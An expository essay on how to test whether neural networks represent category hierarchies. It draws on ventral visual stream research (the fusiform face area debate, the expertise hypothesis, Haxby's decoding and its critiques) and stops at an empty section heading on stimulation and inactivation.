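# Testing whether a neural network represents a hierarchy of categories: lessons from research on the ventral visual stream

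## What it means to say that a network represents a category hierarchy

In a category hierarchy, narrower categories fall under broader ones: every poodle is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Neuroscientists look for such hierarchies in the ventral visual stream, the pathway from early visual cortex to the temporal lobe that supports object recognition. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks, look for them in image classifiers and language models. Both groups often report finding one. But "the network represents a hierarchy" can mean at least five different things, from the modest claim that dogs and chairs evoke different activity to the claim that the network's behaviour depends on a relation between *dog* and *animal*.

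### The ventral stream and how neuroscientists measure it

The ventral stream begins in the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain and runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE*, a study of macaques, gives a rough outline of each area's role: V1 processes contours, V2 the properties of surfaces, V4 colour and shape, and IT integrates the results. Within IT, neurons in area TEO respond to parts of faces, while those in area TE cover a larger part of the visual field and respond to whole faces.

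In humans, the later part of the stream is called occipitotemporal cortex. Some of its regions are category-selective, meaning that they respond more strongly on average to one category than to the others tested. For example, almost everyone has a face-selective region on the fusiform gyrus, and *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* lists other regions selective for words and places.

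Neuroscientists also call the chain of areas from V1 to IT a hierarchy, but they mean a hierarchy of processing stages. A pathway with many stages could still represent the categories poodle, dog and animal without representing that poodles are dogs and dogs are animals.

Most of the evidence comes from electrodes, which record the firing of single neurons, mostly in monkeys, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, mostly in humans. fMRI divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, describe both methods as providing "very impoverished samples" of neuronal activity. Electrodes miss most neurons, and each voxel's signal averages activity across nearby neurons and over time.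 A voxel that responds equally to dogs and cats may contain neurons that respond to both, or a mixture of some that respond to dogs and others that respond to cats.

Each picture yields a list of numbers, called an activation vector, with one number for each neuron or voxel. With 300 voxels, the vector is a point in a 300-dimensional space, and the distance between two points measures how differently the brain responded to the two pictures.

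### The counterparts in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number from the outputs of earlier units. A unit is roughly analogous to a neuron, and a layer's outputs for one input form its activation vector. Looking for a concept in a single unit often works poorly, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that neuroscientists had the same difficulty with single neurons.

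Researchers therefore also look for directions in activation space. They can subtract the average activation vector for pictures without dogs from the average for pictures with dogs. They take the direction of the resulting concept vector to represent *dog*. The further a new activation vector extends in that direction, the more dog-like the network's response is.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a photograph of a poodle, the sum might contain features for curly fur, dogs and grass, each with its own strength, while thousands of others stay at zero. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, caution that this decomposition is not unique. Separately trained SAEs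 can differ in individual features, so a hierarchy among features may be a property of one dictionary rather than of the network.

Methods of analysis have passed from neuroscience to the study of neural networks. In decoding, a researcher trains a classifier to read a property, such as whether the input is a dog, from activation vectors and tests it on new inputs. Interpretability researchers call this probing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes its linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established technique for analyzing brain scans. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also came from neuroscience. It compares two systems by correlating their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs), which record how far apart each system places every pair of inputs.

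### Superordinate, basic and subordinate categories

The usual vocabulary for levels of a hierarchy comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a taxonomy by class inclusion, meaning that each category below the top lies entirely inside one broader category and makes up only part of it. The paper distinguishes three levels: superordinate (*animal*), basic (*dog*) and subordinate (*poodle*). Taxonomies can have more levels than this. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* gives the series collie, dog, mammal, animal, living thing.

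The basic level, on this account, is the most general one at which members still have a lot in common. Rosch and her colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 named categories, and judges then corrected the lists. In the corrected lists, furniture had no common attributes. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged only slightly more, 7.8. In another experiment, students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. They confirmed basic names in 535 milliseconds on average, superordinate names in 591 and subordinate names in 659. Young children also did better at the basic level. Three-year-olds given a set such as two dogs and a vehicle put the right pair together 99% of the time, compared with 55% when the pair shared only a superordinate category, as a dog and a butterfly do.

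The levels of a category hierarchy are not entirely fixed. Rosch and her colleagues had expected maple, trout and eagle to be basic categories, but their students treated *tree*, *fish* and *bird* as basic. They left open whether a fish expert would have done the same. The level at which people categorize fastest also varies between studies. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored*, people sorted pictures faster and more accurately at the superordinate level than at the basic level. Differences in design may explain why this conflicts with the 1976 result. In the 1976 experiment, a false name always came from a different superordinate category, so participants never had to distinguish a chair from a table. Participants in the later study had to distinguish birds from other animals, which is harder.

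Their brain activity changed with the task too. Scalp recordings (EEG) showed very similar patterns for birds and other animals during superordinate sorting, and more distinct patterns during basic-level sorting, from about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A hierarchy in neural data can therefore depend partly on the participants' task. Researchers also choose which reference hierarchy to use. Many interpretability studies use WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words by "is a kind of" relations. It has many more levels between *poodle* and *animal* than most people use.

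### Five claims

The table separates five claims, with dogs as the example.

| Claim | What it means for dogs | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Dogs and other things evoke different activation vectors | A classifier separates new pictures of dogs from new pictures of other things |
| Category boundary | Responses change abruptly between dogs and near-dogs such as wolves and foxes | Responses to many intermediate cases, with a gap or step at the edge of the category |
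| Nesting | Every poodle lies among the dogs, and every dog among the animals | Groups at several levels, each narrower one wholly inside one broader one |
| Inclusion direction | Activity for *dog* brings activity for *animal* with it, but not the other way round | A measure that can differ between the two orders |
| Causal use | The network relies on the relation between *dog* and *animal* | An intervention on the representation that changes behaviour as predicted |

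Distinguishability is the easiest to establish. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, express a closely related idea, sensitivity, as a fraction:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Here s is the property (dog or not), r is the neural response, H(s) is the initial uncertainty about s, and I(s; r) is how much the response reduces that uncertainty. The fraction runs from 0 to 1. Suppose half the pictures show dogs, so that H(s) is one bit, and every response makes either "dog" or "not dog" 90% likely. A classifier that picks the more likely answer would be right 90% of the time, but the sensitivity would be only about 0.53.

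Even a perfect score can come from a response to the wrong property. Pohl and his colleagues imagine searching for neurons that represent ripeness in a variety of apple that turns red as it ripens. Neurons that respond to colour would pass the test. Likewise, if most of the dogs in a set of photographs stand on grass, a response to grass will distinguish dogs.

A classifier can separate two categories even when the network represents no boundary between them. For example, a unit's response might rise smoothly with how dog-like something looks. Pictures of dogs and chairs would fall at opposite ends of its range, and a classifier could separate them without error, but pictures of wolves, foxes, hyenas and seals would fill the gap. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, found this pattern in fMRI data from a face-selective region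 in three people. Nine face concepts evoked a much stronger average response than nine object concepts, but when they plotted all 720 concepts in the data set in order of response, the values formed one continuous, skewed distribution with no visible step. This is good evidence against a boundary in the region's average response, but weaker evidence against one in the pattern across voxels, because averaging discards that pattern.

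A category can have a clear boundary without being nested inside a larger one. A network might group dogs tightly, far from everything else, but have fur coats and plush toys as the nearest neighbors of that group, with fish and beetles farther away among spoons and leaves. Dogs would then have a clear boundary, but no group of animals would contain them. Tree diagrams can hide this failure. They usually come from hierarchical clustering, which starts with single items and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, so it produces a nested tree from any data, even random points. A tree is evidence of a category hierarchy only if its groups are well separated and match the categories.

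Nested groups may also follow a relation other than "is a kind of". Mur and her colleagues describe a cluster of animate objects in IT that contains smaller clusters of faces and bodies. They compare these groupings with Rosch's superordinate and basic levels, but a face is part of an animal, not a kind of animal.

It is harder to tell from distances which category includes the other, because *dog* is exactly as far from *animal* as *animal* is from *dog*. Suppose that a network has one feature for *animal* and one for *dog*, that both are always right, and that 50 of 100 pictures show animals, 20 of which are dogs. The animal feature is active in all 20 cases where the dog feature is active, but the dog feature is active in only 20 of the 50 cases where the animal feature is active. This difference shows that *animal* includes *dog*. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse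 Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, require that an active child feature come with an active parent, which is the first half of this pattern.

Nesting can hold even when this requirement fails. The animal feature might be active on the other 30 animals but not on dogs, because the dog feature is active in its place. SAE researchers call this fault absorption. The dogs' activation vectors could still lie among those of the other animals, but the dog and animal features would never be active together. A feature can also meet the requirement without representing a parent category. If it is active on all 100 pictures, it is active on every dog picture, so the proportion means little unless one knows how often the supposed parent is active overall.

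Finally, even if the features show exactly the right asymmetry, later layers might not use them. Hu and colleagues give examples of unused information from both fields. Categories can be decoded from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Pohl and colleagues note that activity can also spill into a brain area that has no part in the task. A decoder would find the information there too.

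Showing that a network causally uses a hierarchy therefore requires separate evidence. A researcher could remove the animal component from the network's response to a dog and then check its answers. If the network no longer answers that the dog breathes, but still answers that it barks, the result suggests that it uses *animal* for facts about animals in general. An effect on the label "dog" alone would be much weaker evidence, since a network can use a distinction between dogs and non-dogs without any hierarchy.

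Interventions can overstate or understate a component's role. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted song immediately, whereas permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. The silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. In language models, the remaining components can partly compensate for one that researchers remove, so a small effect does not prove that the removed component had no role.

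### What vision research can and cannot teach

Vision scientists have argued over these inferences for decades, using measurements much like those used in interpretability. Hu and colleagues describe similar histories in the two fields. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists proposed that single selective cells explain object recognition. They later studied patterns across many neurons, and used lesions and stimulation to test what those neurons do. Work on image-recognition networks began with units that seemed to detect objects. By 2018, researchers had found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

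Researchers still disagree about what category-selective regions of the brain represent. Ritchie and colleagues accept that category-selective effects are robust, but think the regions respond to whatever is relevant to a kind of behaviour, such as social interaction. Even the split between animate and inanimate things, the usual top branch of a proposed hierarchy, can be interpreted in other ways. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, tested 15 object properties, including animacy, against fMRI responses to 8,640 images. All 15 produced smooth maps across the cortex, and none clearly dominated. Several of the other properties correlate strongly with animacy.

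The analogy between artificial networks and brains is weakest in how much access researchers have. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the differences. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, without noise, for millions of inputs. They know the strength of every connection, they can switch off or edit any unit, and others can study the identical network years later. Neuroscientists record a small share of the cells and soon lose access to those, because probes come out, animals die and neurons change. An intervention that would take months in a monkey may take an afternoon in a network, so researchers have little excuse for relying on decoding alone when they claim that a network causally uses the information they decoded.

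Full access to a network does not settle what a unit's response means. Olah gives the example of a unit that seems to detect dog heads but may detect an ear, an eye, a way that fur parts, or something that tends to appear alongside dogs. The choice of inputs also matters as much as it does in a brain-imaging experiment. Researchers who show a network only dogs and chairs will not learn how it responds to wolves, even if they record every unit.

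## The fusiform face area: what a preference for one category shows

The fusiform face area (FFA) is the face-selective region of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. It is the best-known example of category selectivity, and neuroscientists have argued since 1997 about what its preference for faces shows. The dispute is about when researchers are justified in labelling a region with a category. This matters for testing hierarchy because a claim that a network places *dog* under *animal* usually starts from a unit, feature or region that researchers have labelled "dog", although they don't offer the FFA itself as evidence of a hierarchy.

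### How researchers found and tested the region

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, used fMRI to compare people's responses to faces and to assorted common objects. In 12 of the 15 people, an area of the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces. Neuroscientists call a comparison like this a localiser when they use it to find a region rather than to test it.

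Faces differ from assorted objects in many ways, any of which could have produced the result. They resemble one another, they belong to living people, they attract attention, and viewers usually want to know whose face they are seeing. The researchers therefore located the region separately in each person and ran new comparisons within it, with five people in each comparison.

| Comparison | Rival explanation that it tests |
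|---|---|
| Two-tone faces, intact or scrambled | The region responds to patches of light and dark |
| Faces or houses | It responds to any series of similar objects |
| Faces with the hair hidden, or human hands | It responds to any part of a human body |
| Faces or hands, while watching for repeats | It responds to whatever people attend to or try to tell apart |

The region responded more strongly to faces in all four. Kanwisher and her colleagues concluded that it was selectively involved in perceiving faces.

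In the same year, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues independently found a face-specific area, mainly in the right hemisphere (*Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, 1997). They used flowers as a control category. Flowers shown among meaningless patterns activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides, but flowers shown among objects did not activate it. If the researchers had used only the meaningless patterns for comparison, they might have concluded that part of the gyrus was specific to flowers.

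### Measures of selectivity

A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to noise, but it can be small. Ritchie and colleagues point out that researchers define selectivity in many ways that are not equivalent. Suppose that the signal in region A rises by 2% for faces and 1% for objects, while the signal in region B rises by 0.2% and 0.05%. Region A has the larger difference (1 percentage point against 0.15), but region B has the larger ratio (4 against 2) and the higher score on a common index, the difference divided by the sum (0.60 against 0.33). All three measures would change with a different set of objects.

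A stricter test compares responses to the preferred category with responses to the next most effective one. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, scanned 12 people while they viewed scenes and 19 categories of object. The FFA responded significantly more to faces than to any other category. A scene-selective and a body-selective region passed the same test, but a supposed tool region did not. Earlier work had found that this region responded more to tools than to animals, but in the larger survey it did not respond significantly more to tools than to some other categories, such as fruits and vegetables. The survey also revealed no new regions with strong selectivity for other categories.

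This is much better evidence than a single contrast, but it concerns category averages. Participants saw the pictures in blocks, one category at a time, so the experiment could not show whether an unusual picture from another category would have produced as strong a response as a typical face.

### Circular analysis

The comparisons inside the FFA were convincing partly because they used new data. If researchers choose a region because it prefers faces and then measure that preference on the same data, the region can appear selective even when it isn't. This error is called circular analysis.

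Suppose that 1,000 voxels all respond equally to faces and objects, with a true signal of 1% for each. Random noise makes the measured difference vary across voxels around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A researcher picks the 50 voxels with the largest advantage for faces. In the data used to pick them, these voxels will average about 1.5% for faces and 0.5% for objects, a ratio of three to one. In a second scan, the same voxels will average about 1% for both.

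Circular analysis also exaggerates real effects. Even in a true face region, the voxels that pass the threshold will include many in which noise increased the measured preference for faces, so the ratio calculated from the localiser data is too high. When thousands of voxels are tested separately, some will pass any ordinary significance test by chance. Kanwisher and colleagues noted that testing one region chosen in advance solves this problem too.

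Artificial networks have no measurement noise, but the choice of pictures can have the same effect. If a test uses five pictures of dogs and five of other things, a unit whose responses have nothing to do with dogs has a 1 in 252 chance of responding more strongly to every dog than to any other picture. A layer of 4,096 such units would contain about 16 apparently perfect dog detectors, most of which would fail the same test with ten new pictures.

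### The expertise hypothesis

New data can confirm the FFA's preference without showing that "face" is the right description of it. Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their colleagues proposed the expertise hypothesis, which holds that the FFA is specialised for distinguishing similar members of any category a person knows well, rather than for faces themselves. On this account, faces engage the region because people have a lifetime of practice at telling one person's face from another's, whereas they usually register a mug only as a mug.

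The idea grew out of behavioural research. Turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces more than recognition of most objects. In 1986 Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported a similar inversion effect in dog experts looking at dogs. As *Beyond perceptual expertise* explains, they expected the effect only when the members of a category share a basic arrangement of parts, individuals differ in the exact spacing of those parts, and the viewer has learned to use that spacing.

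To test the hypothesis in the brain, Gauthier's group trained five adults on Greebles, invented objects that come in families and differ within a family in their small protruding parts. The participants trained until they could identify an individual Greeble as fast as its family. Their average time to recognise an individual fell from 1,150 to 450 milliseconds. The group scanned them before, during and after training, and measured how much more the face-selective areas responded to upright pictures than to inverted ones. This difference was larger for faces than for Greebles at first, but by the end of training the gap between faces and Greebles in the right middle fusiform gyrus had shrunk sevenfold.

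The group then scanned 8 bird experts and 11 car experts. The right FFA responded relatively more to birds in the bird experts and to cars in the car experts. Faces still produced the strongest response, and the expertise effect was about a third of the usual difference between responses to faces and objects. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists similar findings for chess and for Digimon cartoon characters. These results are good evidence that experience changes the FFA's response, but they do not show that experience accounts for all of it.

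Defenders of domain specificity, the view that the region is specialised for faces, had several replies. *The fusiform face area* (Kanwisher and Yovel, 2006) relies heavily on people with unusual patterns of impairment. A patient known as CK recognised faces normally but had severe difficulty recognising objects, and could no longer tell apart the toy soldiers he had collected. Conversely, a person with lifelong face blindness learned to recognise Greebles at a normal rate. If recognising faces and recognising objects of expertise depended on one mechanism, the two abilities should be impaired together.

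Ritchie and colleagues object that such clean cases are rare, and that most people with face blindness have other difficulties when tested systematically. Kanwisher and Yovel expect this after brain damage, because most lesions are larger than any one functional region. Kanwisher and Yovel have the better argument here, since a few well-documented dissociations are enough to show that the two abilities can separate. But those cases do not show that the FFA is responsible. Stronger evidence comes from epilepsy patients, who were briefly unable to identify faces when researchers electrically stimulated face-selective sites in the ventral temporal lobe.

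The behavioural evidence for the expertise hypothesis also weakened. According to Kanwisher and Yovel, nobody had published a replication of the dog-expert finding by 2006, and one extensive attempt had failed. They also found little sign of face-like processing in the data from people who had trained on Greebles for about ten hours.

Another objection was that Greebles look like faces. In 2011 Brants and colleagues trained eight people and found that the FFA responded more strongly to upright than to inverted Greebles even before training. They concluded that participants had seen the Greebles as faces from the start. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result...*, 2023) argued that this study had not reproduced the original training. They gave 16 people one of two training programmes, and the FFA's response to Greebles rose after training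 only in the eight who followed the original programme. Face-likeness alone cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups saw Greebles.

Liu and his colleagues also questioned the measure that both earlier studies relied on. Of 18 earlier results for faces that they tabulated, seven showed a stronger FFA response to upright faces than to inverted ones, nine showed no significant difference and two showed the reverse. If faces do not reliably produce the effect, its presence or absence for Greebles is weak evidence of whether the brain treats them as faces. The rise after training does not depend on this measure, but it was measured in only eight people.

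The expertise hypothesis therefore remains a viable explanation for part of the FFA's response, but the dissociations in patients are evidence against it as a complete explanation of face recognition. Neither side of the debate had established how the region responds to most of what people see.

### Selective sampling and the 720 concepts

Ritchie and colleagues argue that most studies of category selectivity use too few kinds of stimulus to show that selectivity exists.

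Suppose that a region's responses to 720 concepts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Nine concepts from the top tenth will average about 0.95, and nine from the bottom half about 0.25. A bar chart of the two averages will show nearly a fourfold difference and suggest two distinct classes, even though there is no gap in the responses. Repeating the experiment with new pictures from the same two ranges will give the same result, so fresh data don't protect against selective sampling.

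The 720 real concepts described earlier came from THINGS, a large collection of object photographs and fMRI responses to them. The distribution of responses had a single peak, even though responses to the nine face concepts and the nine object concepts differed greatly. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, but also animals and body parts.

The single peak is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine concepts are only 1.25% of 720, and a separate group that small might not produce a second peak. The order of the concepts is better evidence. If the region separated human faces from everything else, the face concepts should fill the top places, with a clear drop after them. But other concepts appear among the top ten, and there is no such drop.

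If the region is specific to faces, its response to animals could be explained by the fact that photographs of animals usually include the animal's face, but its response to body parts could not. The data come from only three people, so we can be less confident in the exact order than in the absence of a large gap. Other data sets show a similar pattern. Ritchie and his colleagues cite responses to 20 types of stimulus in the face-selective region of the right fusiform gyrus, which also form one skewed distribution.

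### The best defence of a specialised face region

The strongest evidence for face specificity comes from single neurons in monkeys. Kanwisher and Yovel concede that no experiment can test every possible stimulus, so a supposed face cell might respond even more to something untested, such as an armadillo. They think two studies come about as close as is practical. In one, Földiák and colleagues showed each neuron more than 1,000 natural images. For some neurons, the 70 images that produced the strongest responses all contained faces. Responses then dropped abruptly, with the best image without a face producing less than a fifth of the maximum response.

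Doris Tsao and her colleagues used fMRI to find face-selective patches in two monkeys, then recorded from neurons in those patches. Of the neurons that responded to visual stimuli, 97% responded selectively to faces, most of them exclusively. Kanwisher and Yovel infer that the human FFA's weak response to other objects may come from blurring, because a voxel can include both face neurons and their neighbours. They also infer that weak responses can carry little information about other objects, whereas James Haxby concluded the opposite from distributed patterns of response.

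Blurring might also explain the 720-concept result. If the voxels mixed face neurons with neighbouring neurons that prefer bodies, body parts could rank near the top even if no single neuron responded to both faces and bodies. The individual neurons would then lack the graded distribution found in the voxels.

But the monkey studies have a sampling problem too. Tsao's group tested 96 images from six categories: faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled pictures. Földiák's group used a far wider range of images, but the striking result held only for some neurons and did not describe a whole region. Recording from many neurons across a face region, with hundreds of kinds of object, would test the two accounts more directly. The evidence here supports two compatible findings, that some neurons sharply prefer faces and that the human region's average response has no visible boundary.

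### Behavioural relevance as an alternative

Ritchie and colleagues also propose a different account of occipitotemporal cortex as a whole, in which it represents many properties relevant to behaviour, each spread widely, with only a few of them strong at any one place. The FFA would be a place where properties relevant to social interaction are strong. They motivate this account with the example of a jogger who meets a woman walking a dog. To run past, the jogger needs to judge the woman's speed, the dog's mood, the reach of the leash and the wetness of the grass. These properties belong to different visual categories but matter for the same action. If the jogger stops to pet the dog instead, the same properties are still visible but their importance changes.

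The account predicts broad, graded responses that shift with a person's goals, and some results fit this prediction. In people who had learned to read fonts made from pictures of faces or scenes, regions of the left hemisphere that normally respond to words responded more strongly to those fonts. Peelen and Downing (2017), in *Category selectivity in human visual cortex*, describe experiments in which plain geometric shapes activated the right fusiform gyrus when their movements made them look like social agents. They too connect selective regions with activities such as navigation, tool use and social understanding, but they still hold that the regions have preferred categories.

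*Cognitive Neuroscience* has since published the article by Ritchie and his colleagues. In a commentary, *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, Wen and Bi (2025) fully endorse the move away from categories but ask which behaviours matter most to the visual system, and they argue for language. In experiments they cite, nine-month-old infants formed a category from several examples when they heard a new noun with each one, but not when they heard tones or a phrase without a new word.

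Their question exposes a weakness in the proposal, which is that almost anything visible is relevant to some behaviour, so a researcher can find a behavioural explanation for nearly any response after seeing it. The evidence against a sharp boundary in the FFA's average response is better than the evidence for this replacement. A fair test would hold the pictures constant, change the person's goal and predict in advance which responses should rise.

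### Labelling a unit from its strongest examples

Researchers who study artificial networks often name a unit or an SAE feature after the inputs that activate it most. This samples selectively, because those inputs come from one end of the unit's range of responses. The top examples can still help challenge a label. In the THINGS data, the top ten concepts included animals and body parts, which the comparison of faces with objects had missed. But top examples alone provide little support for a label, because they don't show how the response falls off.

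This matters especially for claims about hierarchy. Suppose a unit is tested on 1,000 pictures, and its 10 strongest responses are all to dogs, its top 50 are to dogs and other mammals, and its top 200 are to animals of many kinds. Whether someone calls it a dog unit or an animal unit will depend on whether they look at 10 pictures or 200. The top 10 always lie inside the top 50, and the top 50 inside the top 200, whatever the unit responds to, so this nesting is not evidence that the unit represents dogs as a kind of mammal and mammals as a kind of animal. One smooth preference for dog-like things could produce the whole pattern without representing any of the three categories.

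Labeling a unit "dog" requires the full distribution of its responses to pictures that were not used to choose the unit. The pictures should include similar animals, such as wolves and foxes, and unusual dogs, since a unit's top examples can all be dogs even if it responds only to some breeds. Földiák's neurons offer a good standard. When images are ranked by the neurons' responses, a long run from one category comes first, followed by a steep drop in response to the best image from outside it.

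## Haxby's distributed patterns: what decoding shows

Most research on the FFA compared average responses. In 2001 James Haxby and his colleagues instead analysed patterns of response across voxels. They could tell what people were looking at even from parts of the cortex that responded more strongly to something else. However, a researcher may be able to decode information that a brain or artificial network never uses.

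### Eight categories and two halves of the data

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, used fMRI to scan six people while they viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense pictures. Each person completed 12 runs, each with one 24-second block per category.

The researchers selected voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose responses differed reliably between categories. They then calculated two patterns for each category, one from the even-numbered runs and one from the odd-numbered runs. They subtracted each voxel's average response across all categories from its response to each one, so that voxels that responded strongly to everything would not make all the patterns look alike.

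Finally, they correlated the patterns across the two halves. If the even-run pattern for chairs resembled the odd-run pattern for chairs more than the odd-run pattern for shoes, they counted a correct identification. They found that 96% of these comparisons were correct, against 50% by chance. In a harder test, a category's pattern in one half had to match its own pattern in the other half better than that of any of the other seven categories. It did so in 83% of cases, against 12.5% by chance.

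The researchers also tested whether this success depended on a few specialised regions. Voxels that prefer faces and voxels that prefer houses might be enough to tell faces from houses, with the pattern elsewhere adding nothing. The researchers therefore repeated each comparison without any voxel that responded most to either of the two categories. They also did the reverse, analysing only the voxels that responded most to one category or group of categories.

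| Voxels included | Average volume (cm³) | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All selected voxels | 22.9 | 96% |
| All except those that responded most to either category compared | 15.4 | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to houses | 9.6 | 93% |
| Only those that responded most to small objects | 6.9 | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to faces | 3.1 | 83% |
| Only those that responded most to cats | 2.6 | 85% |

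Because fMRI blurs neighbouring signals together, Haxby and colleagues also removed the voxels next to the excluded ones. Accuracy was still 92%. They concluded that weak responses are part of the code for an object. They compared this to colour vision, in which a hue can produce the maximum "red" response in red-green neurons and still look orange or violet, depending on small responses in yellow-blue neurons.

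The accuracies may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have used all 12 runs to select voxels, including the runs used for testing. But their selection threshold was strict, and this overlap could not plausibly explain results so far above chance.

It is less clear what information the patterns contained. In data from an earlier experiment, patterns for photographs of faces, houses and chairs also identified line drawings of them, so the patterns did not depend on the brightness or contrast of the photographs. But line drawings preserve shape, so the patterns may have reflected shape. *Partially Distributed Representations of Objects and Faces in Ventral Temporal Cortex* supports this possibility, reporting that an algorithm that classified the pictures themselves tended to confuse the same categories as one that classified people's brain activity.

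The experiment also did not test for a hierarchy. All seven meaningful categories were at the basic level, and the researchers did not check whether cats and faces formed a group apart from chairs and shoes.

### Can a face region tell bottles from shoes?

The 83% accuracy in face-preferring voxels includes comparisons with faces. A region that responded only to faces would still distinguish shoes from faces, so this accuracy is not clear evidence against a specialised face region. A better test is whether the region distinguishes shoes from bottles.

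The result for shoes shows how much this could matter. Using only the face-preferring voxels, the researchers identified shoes in 70% of comparisons with the other seven categories, which was not significantly better than chance. If accuracy were, for example, 95% against faces, houses and scrambled pictures, it would average only 51% against the other four categories.

Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher tested this in 2002. They could distinguish categories from activity across the whole ventral pathway even when the viewpoint, individual object or picture format changed, which supported Haxby. But the FFA, which separated faces from bottles very well, did not accurately separate bottles from shoes. The scene-selective region also did not accurately separate objects other than its preferred kind. They concluded that each region is mainly involved in analysing one class of stimulus.

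Even if a face region did carry some information about bottles and shoes, the brain might not use it. Suppose the FFA responds slightly more to bottles than to shoes because the outlines of bottles are a little more like heads. A researcher could use this difference to tell bottles from shoes. But if the areas that receive the FFA's output use it only to recognise faces, the difference would be a side effect.

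Neither experiment settles the dispute. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained one artificial network on six categories of photographs and analysed its object-encoding layer in the same way. The layer's activity was consistent with both experiments' results, although researchers had used one to support a distributed code and the other specialised regions.

### The case against the decoder's dictum

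Researchers in many decoding studies assume that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. Brendan Ritchie, who later led the analysis of the 720 concepts, criticised this assumption in *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017). The paper calls it the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false because researchers rarely know which differences a classifier is using.

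Their main example is V1, where neurons that respond most strongly to similar orientations cluster in narrow columns. Classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI data, although a typical voxel is too large to resolve the columns. The classifier may use slight imbalances in the mix of columns within each voxel, a large-scale bias across the map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. So even where neuroscientists know that an area represents a property, successful decoding may depend on something else.

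Decoding accuracy can also be misleading when researchers compare areas. In one experiment that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein describe, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from area MT (V5). Yet most neurons in MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Decoding can also miss information that single neurons carry. In some face patches of macaque monkeys, fMRI patterns did not reveal which face the animal was seeing, although single neurons there distinguished individual faces. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the FFA's failure to separate bottles from shoes.

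de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, make a related argument about who receives the signal. A classifier may combine voxels from the whole of V1, whereas a neuron in the next area, V2, receives input from only a small part of it. The researcher can therefore read a pattern that no neuron in V2 could read. They also describe a patient, AG, with a normal-looking map of the visual field in the cortex but a massive loss of vision across that field. An outside observer could use AG's map to work out where an object was, but AG often could not see it.

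Decoding also doesn't reveal the format of the information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two forms differ, but each can be translated into the other. Similarly, a researcher who labels pictures by their place in WordNet may decode those labels from a network that has only a separate code for each species.

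Defenders of decoding can reasonably reply that most researchers use only linear classifiers. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the responses with a threshold, which is roughly what a single neuron could do with its inputs. The retina contains all the visual information that the brain has about a dog, but not in a form that a linear classifier can easily use. If a linear classifier succeeds in IT cortex, earlier areas have done much of the processing that makes the information accessible. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit define information as explicitly represented when a linear classifier can read it out.

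The reply shows that decoding can be good evidence that information is available to later neurons, provided that a later neuron could receive the classifier's inputs. fMRI data often don't meet this condition. Even when the condition is met, later neurons may give the informative inputs no weight.

Evidence about behaviour can help show whether the brain uses the information that a decoder finds. In a shape-recognition task, researchers could decode the shape from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, but decoding matched participants' performance only in the lateral occipital cortex, where it succeeded when they answered correctly and failed when they made mistakes. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein prefer a more exact test, in which researchers use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the positions of activation vectors. In two studies they cite, people categorised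 a picture faster when its vector lay further from the boundary between categories. This is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone, but an area's activity can correlate with behaviour without causing it.

### Stimulation and inactivation

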